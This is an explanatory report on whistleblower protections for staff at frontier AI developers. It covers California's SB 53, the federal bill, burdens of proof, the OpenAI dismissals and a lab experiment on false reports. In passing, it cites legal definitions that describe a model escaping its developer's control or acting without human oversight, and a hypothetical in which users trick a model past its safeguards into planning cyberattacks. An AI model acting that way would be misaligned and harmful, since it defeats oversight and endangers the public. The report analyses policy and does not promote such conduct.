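# Misuse and false alarms under AI whistleblower laws with broad safety standards

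## What AI safety disclosure laws protect and what critics fear

Whistleblower laws prohibit employers from punishing workers who report certain kinds of wrongdoing. In the United States, most cover reports that an employer has broken the law. Since 2024, legislators have been writing laws and bills for companies that develop the most advanced AI systems. These also protect workers who report a serious danger to the public, even if nobody has broken a rule. California's version took effect in January 2026, and Congress has been considering its own.

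Critics raise three objections to the wider protection. A weak performer might file a safety warning to become harder to dismiss. An employee might take trade secrets out of the company and claim that this was a protected disclosure. And regulators might receive so many speculative warnings that they miss the real ones.

People loosely use "whistleblower case" for both safety reports and retaliation complaints. A *safety report* is an insider's disclosure that an employer's conduct is dangerous or unlawful. A *retaliation complaint* is a claim that the employer punished someone for making a safety report. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a case that raises both issues. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. The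 company said her departure was unrelated to those objections and attributed it to sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Whether the launch was dangerous is a separate question from why OpenAI fired her. An employee who was right about the danger can still lose a retaliation complaint, and one who was wrong can win. We can therefore learn little about how many safety reports were true from the outcomes of retaliation complaints.

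### Why protect a report when nobody has broken a rule

In May 2024 news broke that OpenAI was pressing departing employees to sign sweeping promises not to criticise the company, and that those who refused could lose equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher there, refused and put nearly $2 million at risk before the company backed down. The following month 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking for a "right to warn". They wrote that ordinary whistleblower protections focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated.

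Bullock and Arnold (2025) illustrate the gap with a hypothetical case in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*. A company trains a model that beats its rivals. A routine safety test then reveals that a user who tricks the model past its safeguards can get it to plan and execute cyberattacks that cause tens of millions of dollars in damage and cripple critical infrastructure. In its hurry, the company adds safeguards that its own staff think are easy to get around, and it publicly misdescribes the test results. Bullock and Arnold think a prosecutor might win a conviction after a disaster, but they call the illegality "highly uncertain". If the company had fired an employee for confidentially giving the test results to a government agency, she might well have had no remedy under the law of mid-2025.

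California's officials reached a similar view. In September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an earlier AI safety bill that would have let employees report any model capable of causing critical harm, as The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) explained. Newsom then convened a working group of experts. Its June 2025 report pointed out that a company can release a model in breach of its own safety policy, at clear risk to the public, without violating any statute, and it suggested that legislators consider protecting a broader range of reports. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a staff analysis of the bill that followed, argues that most government bodies cannot evaluate these models without help from insiders, so if insiders are silenced, nobody outside the company will know about the risks.

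Existing laws already protect federal employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger and railroad workers who report hazardous conditions, whether or not anyone has broken a rule. If a statute bans the dumping of a named chemical, the employee, the employer and the judge can all check whether it was dumped. Under a danger standard, the employee must first judge whether something is dangerous, and in AI, experts disagree on that question. All three objections stem from this reliance on the employee's judgement.

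### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires developers of the largest AI models to publish information about those models. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also explain how they manage catastrophic risk. The act's whistleblower rules are in sections 1107 and 1107.1 of the state's Labor Code.

Section 1107.1, as published by FindLaw, protects employees who disclose information showing that the developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" stemming from a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has violated the Act's transparency rules. In both cases, the employee needs "reasonable cause to believe" that the information shows the danger or violation. This *reasonable-belief standard* protects an employee who had reasonable grounds for a report, even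 if the report proves wrong.

*Catastrophic risk* has a narrow meaning, which FindLaw gives in the text of section 1107. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will play a material part in a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also take one of these forms:

- the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
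- the model, with no meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- the model escapes the control of its developer or user.

Bullock and Arnold's hypothetical company would probably fall outside the danger part of this law for two reasons. First, damage in the tens of millions of dollars is far below the billion-dollar threshold, though crippling a hospital or power grid might injure enough people to count. Second, a person who tricks a model into attacking a target is directing the attack, so the model is not acting without human oversight. The employee would do better to rely on the second kind of content, because SB 53 forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk and the company has misdescribed its tests.

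The law also limits who is protected. Only a *covered employee* is protected for reporting a danger that involves no violation, and section 1107 defines the term as an employee "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". These incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk, a loss of control that injures someone, and damaging theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. It is not yet clear how many people the definition covers. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that a broad reading could cover everyone who works on information security, while a narrow one could cover only the few safety team members who deal with catastrophic risk. Other employees are still protected by California's general whistleblower statute, section 1102.5, when they report legal violations, including violations of SB 53. Contractors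 have neither protection. Legislators removed them from the bill in September 2025, along with outside auditors and red-teamers, the testers who attack a model to find its flaws.

A covered employee may report to the state Attorney General, a federal authority, a person with authority over her, or another covered employee with the power to investigate or correct the problem. The list does not include journalists or campaign groups. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who reported, and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter. An employee needs only good faith to use this channel. But LawAI points out that an employee who reports in good faith without reasonable cause has no claim under section 1107.1 if the company identifies and punishes her.

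An employee who brings a retaliation complaint must first show, on the balance of the evidence, that her report was a *contributing factor* in the employer's decision, meaning that it played some part, even if not the main one. To use the *same-action defence*, the employer must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a much higher standard, that it would have taken the same step for legitimate reasons without the report. This is its only defence at that stage. A court can also order the employer not to act against her while the case is pending, but the employer can still discipline her for unrelated conduct. If she wins, she can recover legal fees. The state can fine the employer at most $10,000 per violation for retaliation, which LawAI reasonably calls meagre for companies of this size.

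Nobody outside the Attorney General's office can yet say how often people use these rights. The first annual summary of covered employees' reports, anonymised and aggregated, is due from January 2027.

### The federal bill and the other states

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, S. 1792, in May 2025 with senators from both parties. It would protect reports of a violation of federal law, of a security flaw that could let outsiders steal an AI system, and of a company's failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger", whether it threatens national security or the health or safety of the public. The bill sets no minimum number of casualties for such a danger. Sayidali and colleagues add that courts interpreting the same phrase in older law have not required a catastrophe.

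The bill is broad in other ways too. Fisher Phillips, an employment law firm that represents employers, read its definition of AI as covering almost any AI system, so a company that merely uses AI tools might face claims. The bill would protect reports to regulators, law enforcement, supervisors and anyone inside the company who the reporter reasonably believes can investigate. Fisher Phillips says the bill covers independent contractors, while Sayidali and colleagues attribute that coverage to a later version. A worker who suffered retaliation would go first to the Department of Labor and then to court, where she could win reinstatement, double back pay and damages. Confidentiality and arbitration agreements could not waive these rights. The bill would not protect disclosures that are deliberately false or made in bad faith.

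Congress had not passed the bill by 20 August 2026, when Sayidali and colleagues reviewed its prospects. In June Grassley and Senator Chris Coons had offered nearly identical text as an amendment to the defence authorisation act, which Congress passes every year, so the amendment gives the proposal its best chance of a vote. The Great American AI Act, a broad rival draft, also has whistleblower provisions. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a plan by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan to override state AI laws for three years. Obernolte also sponsors the House version of Grassley's bill.

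New York's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, included whistleblower protections for employees and contractors when it passed the legislature in 2025, but the final law does not. According to the San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, New York will rely on its existing whistleblower statute, which already protects workers who reasonably believe they are reporting a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. An AI engineer in New York therefore has to meet a lower standard for protection than one in California, under a statute not written with AI in mind. Illinois has adopted a framework that Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a multi-author report from the Carnegie Endowment, traces to SB 53.

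### Who raised the three worries

Nobody quoted in California's bill analyses said outright that poor performers might abuse whistleblower protection. In their letters against SB 53, the trade associations wrote only of "abuse" in general. The closest statement came from a supporter, Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, a group that co-sponsored the bill. Gandhi told the San Francisco Public Press that if protection reached too many people, the number who "might take advantage of this in an unfair way to the companies" would go "really high". Fisher Phillips advised employers that a thorough personnel process, which can show that a sanction was fair and consistent, is among the best defences to whistleblower complaints. This advice applies to disputes over ordinary dismissals, but the firm did not accuse anyone of abusing the law.

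Frank Anechiarico and James Jacobs argued in *The Pursuit of Absolute Integrity* (1996), a study of anti-corruption rules in New York City's government, that employees could use whistleblower protection to shield themselves from discipline. To apply the argument to an AI company, suppose an engineer on a safety team learns that her manager is preparing to dismiss her. She tells that manager that a model poses a catastrophic risk. Under SB 53, she does not have to report it to anyone else. Nobody can quickly show that she is wrong, because her claim is about a probability. If the company dismisses her a month later, she only has to show that the report played some part, and the company must then prove its case to a higher standard. A cautious manager would therefore keep her on, even if she never sued or threatened to.

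Critics fear that AI whistleblower laws could expose developers' trade secrets. A *trade secret* is information that has economic value because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. In July 2025 the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection printed a letter from the California Chamber of Commerce and allied technology associations, who wrote that the whistleblower chapter "needs additional protection against abuse" because it could affect developers' trade secrets, intellectual property and reputation. They thought the definition of a covered person was loose enough that it might include anyone who tests a model. Gandhi said that the AI companies had pressed the same concern with the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener. Bullock and Arnold, who favour these laws, conceded that an overly broad statute "might allow disgruntled employees to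 steal from their former employers with impunity" and pass technical secrets to competitors.

The worry is serious in this industry because a convincing report that a model is dangerous may have to explain how the company trained it and where its safeguards fail. Such a report can leak secrets, and a leak can't be undone. Bullock and Arnold propose limiting the recipients to officials and people inside the company, as both SB 53 and the federal bill do. Federal trade secret law separately provides immunity for some confidential reports to officials. But limiting recipients does not settle what happens to documents an employee has already copied, or how well a state office would guard them.

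*SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, reproduces the fullest statement of the concern about speculation, which the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet sent in September 2025. The groups called the danger standard "inherently subjective". They argued that the law needs a bright line because researchers try new things in new settings and disagree about what counts as a risk, and that existing law supplies one by protecting reports of illegal acts. Fisher Phillips likewise warned employers about complaints over "subjective concerns".

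The associations' letter misdescribes the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which it cites as proof that existing law is adequate. The associations wrote that the act protects reports of "substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety", but it was a response to the Enron scandal and protects reports of fraud. If it did protect reports of danger, it would be a precedent for the standard the associations were opposing.

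Critics complained that companies would be unsure of their legal position, not that regulators would receive more reports than they could handle. LawAI, a supporter, comes closer to that second concern when it says companies could prevent "over-zealous reporting" to the Attorney General by telling staff which incidents they have already reported. The full argument about excessive reporting has to be assembled from such remarks. Thousands of people work at these companies, and many of them hold strong views about catastrophic risk. A report takes little effort to file but may take an agency weeks of expert time to assess, and LawAI says California's agencies still need access to that expertise. If *precision*, the share of reports received that are true, is low enough, officials may start to skim all reports, including the one that matters.

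Other critics make the opposite complaint, that SB 53 protects too little. *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, in Tech Policy Press, objects that the law demands more than a good-faith concern. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, an advocacy group, told the San Francisco Public Press that an employee would need "a crystal ball" to prove that a risk would cause so much damage. The Public Press reported that the law gives no protection before harm occurs, except to someone who accurately predicts a catastrophe. Both statements overstate the law's limits. Section 1107.1 covers a danger that has not yet done any harm, and the employee needs reasonable cause for her belief, not proof or a correct forecast. Still, it is hard to see how an engineer could tell whether a flaw threatens more than 50 people or only 40. A threshold like that will deter some sound reports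 as well as some speculative ones.

### Mistaken, dishonest and self-interested reports

The word "abuse" in the associations' letter could cover several things that the law treats differently. Suppose an evaluator at an AI company reports that a model helped a tester design a biological weapon.

If the employee misread the test log and the model did not do what she reported, she has made an *unfounded report*, meaning that the danger or violation does not exist, whatever she believed. SB 53 still protects her if a reasonable person could have read the log the same way. If she forged the log, she has made a *knowingly false report*, which is an unfounded report that the person making it knew was untrue. SB 53 does not protect her in that case, because she had no reasonable cause to believe the report.

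Now suppose the log is genuine and she read it correctly, but she had known about the result for months and reported it only when her manager began to document her poor work. This is a *self-protective report*, one made mainly to gain protection from dismissal or discipline. The report is still true, and the public needs the information regardless of her motive. Section 1107.1 contains no test of motive, so it protects her report, though the company can still dismiss her if it proves that it would have done so anyway. The federal bill is less clear because it excludes bad-faith disclosures. A court that took "bad faith" to include selfish motives could strip protection from an accurate warning.

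Investigators will often be unable to tell these cases apart. A report is *substantiated* when the body that investigated it has confirmed it. An unsubstantiated report may still be true, because the evidence may have been out of reach or the agency may not have looked. California's Attorney General might not look, for example, because, as LawAI points out, the office has no clear mandate to intervene when nobody has broken the law. Warnings about probabilities are also hard to check. If an engineer reports a one-in-twenty chance of disaster and no disaster follows, she may still have been right, since that was the likely outcome by her own estimate.

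## How whistleblower protection could shelter a poor performer

Filing a report to protect her job helps a weak employee only if she could win a retaliation complaint, or if her employer fears she could. The critics' first worry therefore depends on what each side would have to prove.

### The steps of a retaliation case

The AI laws take their rules of proof from AIR21, a federal law from April 2000 that protects aviation workers who report breaches of air safety rules. OSHA (2003), the branch of the Labor Department that investigates retaliation complaints, later issued the procedures for using it. OSHA's *Wendell H. Ford Aviation Investment and Reform Act for the 21st Century* contains the text of the relevant section, 49 U.S.C. 42121.

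1. **Protected report.** The worker shows that she reported something the law covers. Under AIR21 that is a violation, or alleged violation, of aviation safety law.
2. **Employer's knowledge.** She shows that the employer knew. A manager who had never heard of the report can't have punished her for it. The Office of Administrative Law Judges' *Aviation Investment and Reform Act for the 21st Century Whistleblower Digest* (2013), a guide to past rulings, gives this point its own heading.
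3. **Adverse action.** She shows that the employer dismissed her, demoted her or otherwise treated her worse.
4. **Contributing factor.** She shows that the report played some part in that decision. Zuckerman Law, a firm that represents whistleblowers, lists the usual circumstantial evidence, which includes suspicious timing, explanations that shift and sudden changes in the employer's practices.
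5. **Same-action defence.** If she has proved all this, the employer can still win by showing, with clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same thing without the report.

The worker has to prove her side of the case only on the balance of the evidence, so anything over 50% is enough. The company has to meet the "clear and convincing" standard. Courts put no number on that standard, but take 75% as an illustration. Suppose a jury accepts that the report played a part in the dismissal and thinks it 60% likely that the company would have dismissed the worker anyway. The company would win under an ordinary civil standard but loses under AIR21, because 60% is below the 75% it needs.

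AIR21 also requires OSHA to dismiss a complaint without investigating it if the worker can't make a basic showing on the fourth step, or if the employer can already prove the fifth.

Congress borrowed these burdens for the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the 2002 law on corporate fraud, and the U.S. Supreme Court decided a dispute under that act in *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (2024). Trevor Murray wrote research on mortgage-backed securities at UBS, where federal rules required him to certify that his reports reflected his own views. He told his supervisor that two leaders of the trading desk were pressing him to skew his reports. The supervisor, who had recently given him a strong performance review, recommended removing him, and UBS fired him. A jury found for Murray. An appeals court threw out the verdict because the trial judge had not required him to prove "retaliatory intent", which the courts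 took to mean something like ill will. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed the appeals court.

The ruling means that even a well-meaning employer can be liable. A commentary on JD Supra describes a bank that moves an employee like Murray because it thinks he would be happier in a job without those rules. His complaint would still have contributed to the decision. But Schramm-Strosser, Fuqua and Berkowitz stress in *SCOTUS*, an analysis for employers, that a worker must prove that the report helped cause the dismissal.

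UBS and its supporters had warned that without an intent requirement, innocent employers would be liable for legitimate personnel decisions. Critics of the AI laws have a similar fear. The Court answered that the same-action defence protects an employer that would have taken the same step against an otherwise identical employee who had made no report. It acknowledged that Congress could have chosen a framework kinder to employers, but said Congress had deliberately not done so.

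In February 2025 the same appeals court overturned Murray's victory and ordered a new trial, holding that the jury instructions had made the standard too easy to meet. According to Employment Law Worldview's *U.S. Supreme Court Holds SOX Whistleblowers Not Required to Show Retaliatory Intent*, the trial judge had told jurors that a report was a contributing factor if it "tended to affect in any way" the bank's decision. Zuckerman Law defines a contributing factor in nearly the same words, so lawyers disagree about how small a part a report can play and still count.

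### Which burdens the AI laws use

SB 53 uses the same two burdens, and adds that the employer's reasons must be "legitimate" and "independent". LawAI points out that another section of the California Labor Code, 1102.6, already applied these burdens to employees who report violations of law. SB 53 changed the first step by no longer requiring a covered employee to point to a violation.

The federal bill, the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), is less complete. It adopts AIR21's procedures for complaints to the Labor Department, "including the legal burdens of proof". If the department has not made a final decision within 180 days, the worker can take the case to a federal court and ask for a jury, but the clause on court cases sets time limits and no burdens of proof. Sarbanes-Oxley applies the AIR21 burdens in court too. A judge might read them into the AI bill, or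 might rely on its ban on punishing someone "because of" a report and require the worker to prove that she would have kept her job if she had not made the report. *AWPA Suggested Amendments* (2026), by AIWI, a group that campaigns for AI whistleblowers, rates the bill's burden of proof as best practice. That is fair for complaints to the Labor Department, but a worker who goes to court could face a much harder test. Congress could settle the matter by adding one sentence on the burdens of proof in court.

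AIR21 also withdraws protection from an employee who deliberately breaks a safety rule without instructions from her employer, and neither AI text includes this exception. An engineer who secretly disabled a safeguard and then reported the danger might therefore have made a protected report under SB 53, though her employer would have a very good reason to dismiss her for disabling the safeguard.

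### One engineer, with and without a paper trail

In a hypothetical case, an engineer on the safety team of a large California developer does poor work, and her manager plans to dismiss her on 16 June. On 9 June she tells him that a model's safeguards against helping with biological weapons are failing, which could lead to mass deaths. She is a covered employee and has reasonable grounds for her warning. Without those grounds, her legal claim would fail at the first step, however the company had handled her dismissal.

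In one version, the company has kept records. Her January review rated her work below standard. In March her manager gave her a written improvement plan, and in May he recorded that she had missed its targets. On 2 June he and the personnel department agreed by email to dismiss her on the 16th.

She can easily show that she made a report, that her manager knew and that the company dismissed her. She has trouble with the fourth step, because a report made on 9 June can't have contributed to a decision made on 2 June. She might do better if the company changed something after she reported, for instance by bringing the date forward or cutting her severance pay, since the report could have influenced that change. But even if a judge let the dismissal claim proceed, the company could use the email and the reviews as evidence. It should also show that it dismissed other engineers who failed such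 plans. If it usually gave them another six months, its defence is weaker, because the question is how it would have treated her had she kept quiet.

In the other version, her work is just as bad and the manager is just as determined, but he has only spoken to her about it. Her last written review rated her as meeting expectations. He writes down his reasons on 17 June, when the personnel department asks for them.

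Here she has a good case. The company praised her work, she raised a danger, and a week later the company dismissed her, with no earlier record of complaints about her. A jury could easily infer that the report contributed. The company must then rely on the manager's memory, perhaps supported by a colleague who heard him complain about her. The jury might think he is probably telling the truth and still not find his evidence clear and convincing. She would then win, even though the company would have dismissed her without the report.

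This is the result critics fear, and the law allows it. But the evidence in the engineer's case looks much like the evidence in Murray's: a good review, then a report, then a quick dismissal. A court can't tell whether the manager neglected his paperwork or invented the poor performance after the report annoyed him. If the employer had to prove its defence only on the balance of the evidence, the engineer would be more likely to lose, but so would an honest employee whose employer told a plausible lie.

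California's provision for temporary court orders widens the gap between the two versions. Under section 1107.1, as published by FindLaw, a judge must grant appropriate relief if there is reasonable cause to believe that retaliation occurred. The judge must also consider whether the dismissal will frighten other employees, and an appeal does not suspend the order. If the company kept no record of the engineer's poor work, she could be back at her desk while the case continues. A court probably wouldn't reinstate her if the company had recorded months of poor work, because that should count as unrelated conduct, for which the company may still dismiss her.

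AIWI wants Congress to go further and presume retaliation, unless the employer can rebut it, whenever an employer acts against someone within 90 days of a report. This would change little in the undocumented version, where the timing is already most of the engineer's case. In the documented version, it would get her past the step where she is now most likely to fail, and the company would have to produce its email to defeat her claim. The presumption would also help an honest employee whose only evidence is timing, but of the proposals for the federal bill, it would do the most to help someone who timed a report to head off a dismissal.

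### Why a company might pay to end a weak case

A company that would win in court may still prefer to settle. Take a hypothetical two-year case in which the engineer loses $800,000 in earnings, her lawyers cost $400,000, and the company's lawyers cost $700,000. If she wins, the company pays her lost earnings and legal fees, a total of $1.2 million, on top of its own costs. If she loses, each side bears its own costs, so the company still spends $700,000.

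If the company with good records has a 10% chance of losing, fighting the case to the end costs it $820,000 on average, made up of $120,000 in damages and fees and $700,000 for its own lawyers. With poor records and a 60% chance of losing, the average is $1.42 million. The risk of losing is six times as high, but the total cost less than doubles because the company's own legal bill is most of the expense when the engineer's case is weak. On these figures alone, even the company with good records would save money by paying the engineer several hundred thousand dollars to settle.

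She could not easily extract that much, however. If she paid her own lawyers, she would spend $400,000 to pursue a 10% chance at $1.2 million, which is worth $120,000. A lawyer working for a share of the winnings would make a similar calculation and turn her down. With these numbers, a lawsuit is worth bringing only if the chance of winning is above one in three, so the undocumented engineer, at 60%, would sue. A company that understands this can refuse the documented engineer's demands, expecting her not to sue.

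The federal bill would make weaker claims worth bringing, since it doubles back pay. In the example, the award would rise to $1.6 million plus legal fees, and the worker could expect to gain from suing if the chance of winning were above one in five. The award could be smaller in practice, because courts normally subtract what the worker earns in a new job, and a dismissed AI engineer may find one quickly. It could also be far larger if a court counted lost shares. AIWI says the case law on shares an employee has not yet fully earned is unsettled.

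A complaint to an agency is much cheaper for the worker than a lawsuit, but the employer still has to answer it and will recover little if it wins. Under AIR21, a successful worker recovers all her reasonable costs, while an employer that defeats a frivolous or bad-faith complaint can recover at most $1,000. California's Section 1107.1 provides for legal fees only when the employee wins. So even the engineer whose poor performance was documented might get a modest settlement, roughly what it would cost the company to answer her complaint. An AI company may pay more than that to avoid handing over internal safety tests as evidence or facing a public trial about a model it is about to release.

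Delay adds to the pressure. AIR21 gives OSHA 60 days to investigate. In a case that later went before a judge at the U.S. Department of Labor, a worker complained on 9 November 2007 that his employer had fired him for reporting unsafe practices to the aviation regulator. OSHA found in his favour on 22 April 2010, 895 days later. An employer may spend that long paying lawyers without knowing whether it will have to reinstate the worker. But a large company can afford the wait better than someone without a salary, so a worker with a strong claim may accept a poor settlement offer.

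A settlement is weak evidence of who was right. Under AIR21, the parties can settle at any time before the final order if the Labor Department agrees, and the case then ends without a finding on whether the employer retaliated.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Outsiders often can't judge a case that hasn't settled, either. Ryan Beiermeister, the OpenAI executive who lost her job in January 2026, had opposed an "adult mode" that would let ChatGPT produce erotica. According to The Currency's *OpenAI executive who opposed adult mode fired for sexual discrimination*, the company dismissed her after a leave of absence, though it said she had made "valuable contributions". OpenAI accused her of discriminating against a colleague, which she called "absolutely false".

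The public facts fit both accounts. She objected to a product and lost her job within weeks, timing that whistleblowers' lawyers look for. But someone who objects to a product can also mistreat a colleague, and an employer that believes she did may have to act regardless of her objection. To choose between the accounts, one would need to know when the colleague complained, who investigated, whether the people who decided to dismiss her were the ones she had opposed, and what OpenAI did in similar cases. That information is mostly in personnel files, which a company has good reason to keep private even if it has done nothing wrong.

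Commentators have been suspicious of the firing. Landymore, in *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT's "Adult Mode"*, reported both accounts under the line "This is shady." Sayidali and colleagues were more careful, writing that almost no one can prove the firing was retaliation, and that this is itself a message to everyone still at the company. That may be so, but OpenAI also can't easily prove to the public that it wasn't retaliation.

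SB 53 had been in force for only days, and its danger provision is limited to catastrophic risk, which does not include erotica or harm to children from a chatbot. Beiermeister would have been protected in California only if she had reported a violation of law. The federal bill might have covered her if a court accepted that the product posed a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety.

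A dispute in October was closer to what these laws cover. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for what it called a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found violations of its policies on sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Balesni said they had been fired for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, a nonprofit evaluator that OpenAI had brought in to investigate a security incident. He said talking to METR was his job.

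In this case the alleged misconduct and the alleged safety work may be the same act, so the word "independent" in SB 53 matters. The law doesn't list METR as a recipient, so a message to METR would probably not be a protected report, and OpenAI could cite it as an independent reason for dismissal. If the researchers had earlier raised the same dangers with their managers, those reports might be protected. A court would then have to decide whether OpenAI would have dismissed a colleague who had shared the same information but had never raised a concern.

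OpenAI did not publicly accuse any of the four of poor work, so neither dispute is an example of a poor performer using a safety report for protection.

### How far the critics' inference holds

A safety report makes a dismissal riskier for the employer, as critics say, but none of these laws forbids dismissing someone for bad work. Each requires strong proof that the bad work was reason enough for the dismissal, and a company that reviews its staff regularly will often have that proof before anyone reports anything.

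Whistleblower protection shelters poor performers most where management is informal. A fast-growing company may give everyone kind reviews, tolerate weak engineers for years and then decide to be stricter. The first engineer it dismisses under the new policy can point to the other weak engineers it kept. If she has just filed a safety report, the company will struggle to show that it would have treated her the same way had she not filed it. The company cannot repair the record afterwards, because a manager who starts documenting her faults the day after her report gives her more evidence of retaliation.

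Keeping good records takes up managers' time, and an employer that wants to be rid of a persistent critic can fill her file with poor reviews before she makes a formal report. Her reviews would then look like those of the documented engineer above, and she could lose whistleblower protection even though her report was honest.

Before SB 53, a California employee who wanted to misuse whistleblower protection could already allege a violation of law, and her employer would have faced the same burden of proof. SB 53 also lets her make a claim about future danger, which is harder to disprove, but only if she works on critical safety risks and can give reasonable grounds for fearing a catastrophe. These limits leave less room for misuse than the trade associations' letters suggest. The broader federal bill would leave more room than SB 53 does.

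The rules of proof can't show how many people would use either opening. That number depends on whether workers file false reports when protection is easy to get, which researchers have tested in a laboratory, and on how often retaliation complaints succeed under older laws. It also depends on how often cautious managers avoid a dispute by keeping a weak engineer, which court records won't show.

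## A laboratory test of false reports under easy protection

Court records seldom show whether a reporter knew a claim was untrue, and they can't show how much misconduct went unreported. Researchers can observe both in a laboratory. *Whistleblower Protection* (Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider, 2018) tested the critics' worry about weak employees with a game played for money at the University of Hamburg, varying how easily an employee could gain protection from dismissal.

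### The game

The 600 subjects, nearly all students, played 30 rounds in groups of four, and a computer reshuffled the groups after every round. Each group had an employer, an employee, a prosecutor and a third party who made no decisions. Each round had four steps.

1. The employer learns whether the employee's productivity is high or low, which is equally likely, and decides whether to break a fictitious law. Breaking it earns the employer 50 points and costs the third party 70.
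2. The employee decides whether to ask the prosecutor to investigate.
3. The prosecutor sees only whether the employee has reported, and can investigate at a cost of 20 points. An investigation always reveals the truth. If the employer broke the law, the employer pays a fine of 60 points and the third party gets 20 back.
4. The employer decides whether to dismiss the employee, who earns 40 points by staying and nothing otherwise.

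A low-productivity employee produced 30 points for the employer, a high-productivity employee 80, and a replacement 70. An employer therefore gained 40 points by replacing a low-productivity employee and lost 10 by replacing a high-productivity one. The researchers paid each subject for three randomly chosen rounds, at one euro per 15 points. Subjects earned €21 on average, including a €12 fee for turning up.

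Employees had to say in advance what they would do if the employer broke the law and what they would do if the employer obeyed it, so the researchers could count false reports directly. Employees in the game always knew what the employer had done, so no false report could be an honest mistake.

Each subject played under only one rule. The four main rules were:

- no protection, so the employer could dismiss anyone;
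- protection on reporting, so the employer could not dismiss an employee who had reported, truthfully or not;
- protection if the report led to an investigation;
- protection only if the investigation found misconduct.

Protection on reporting was a simplified version of the reasonable-belief standard.

Before running the sessions, Mechtenberg and colleagues predicted how players would act if they cared mainly about their own points. They also assumed that employees dislike seeing misconduct go undetected, that some employers dislike keeping a reporter on, and that prosecutors investigate whenever they receive a report and never otherwise. Without protection, a weak employee will lose the job anyway, so has no reason to hide the truth or to lie. A strong employee may keep quiet about misconduct for fear of retaliation. If reporting alone gives protection, weak employees should always report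 and strong ones should report only real misconduct. Employers with strong employees should then break the law less often, because nobody stays silent out of fear. If protection requires proof, a false report gains nothing, so false reports should disappear.

### What employees did

The table gives results in per cent for the four main rules and two variations. The false-report rate is the share of employees who reported an employer who had obeyed the law, and the true-report rate is the share who reported one who had broken it. Where a cell has two figures, the first is for weak employees and the second for strong ones.

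| Rule | False reports | True reports | Reports investigated | Employers breaking the law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 23 / 14 | 76 / 64 | 93 | 38 / 42 |
| Protection on reporting | 81 / 38 | 97 / 89 | 65 | 39 / 56 |
| Protection if investigated | 72 / 27 | 90 / 81 | 79 | 31 / 56 |
| The same, but an investigation costs the employer 10 points | 72 / 31 | 95 / 85 | 74 | 33 / 57 |
| Protection only if misconduct is found | 19 / 5 | 92 / 80 | 79 | 20 / 46 |
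| The same, but investigations miss 30% of misconduct | 22 / 17 | 86 / 76 | 73 | 32 / 65 |

Weak employees behaved much as the critics would expect. When a report was enough to save their jobs, 81% of them would report an innocent employer, compared with 23% when it gained them nothing. They also learned with practice, as their false-report rate rose from 77% in the first ten rounds to 90% in the last ten.

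The model had not predicted that strong employees would lie as well. Under easy protection, 38% of strong employees would file a false report, even though they had almost nothing to fear: employers dismissed only 1% of those who kept quiet. Of the 44 subjects who played a strong employee with an innocent employer, 16 never filed a false report and 10 always did. Those 10 were more risk-averse on average, and Mechtenberg and colleagues suggest that they used reports as free insurance against dismissal.

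The same protection also increased true reports, by 21 percentage points among weak employees and by 25 among strong ones. Some of the additional true reports from weak employees were presumably self-protective, but they were as useful to the prosecutor as any others. Mechtenberg and colleagues quote a practitioner who had seen employees under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act raise issues with "some merit" to protect themselves from the consequences of "marginal performance".

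### The prosecutor's choice

Prosecutors investigated 93% of reports when there was no protection and only 65% when reporting alone gave protection. The payoffs suggest a reason. A prosecutor began each round with 60 points and ended it with one of these totals:

| | Employer broke the law | Employer obeyed the law |
|---|---|---|
| Prosecutor investigates | 50 | 40 |
| Prosecutor does nothing | 40 | 60 |

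If a report is true with probability *p*, investigating earns 50*p* + 40(1 − *p*) on average, or 40 + 10*p*. Doing nothing earns 40*p* + 60(1 − *p*), or 60 − 20*p*. Investigating therefore earns more when 30*p* is greater than 20, which means more than two thirds of reports must be true.

Without protection, 71% of reports were true, and investigating a report earned more points on average (47.1) than ignoring it (45.8). When reporting gave protection, 58% of reports were true, and investigating a report earned fewer points on average (45.8) than ignoring it (48.4). A prosecutor who cared only about points should therefore have switched from investigating every report to investigating none.

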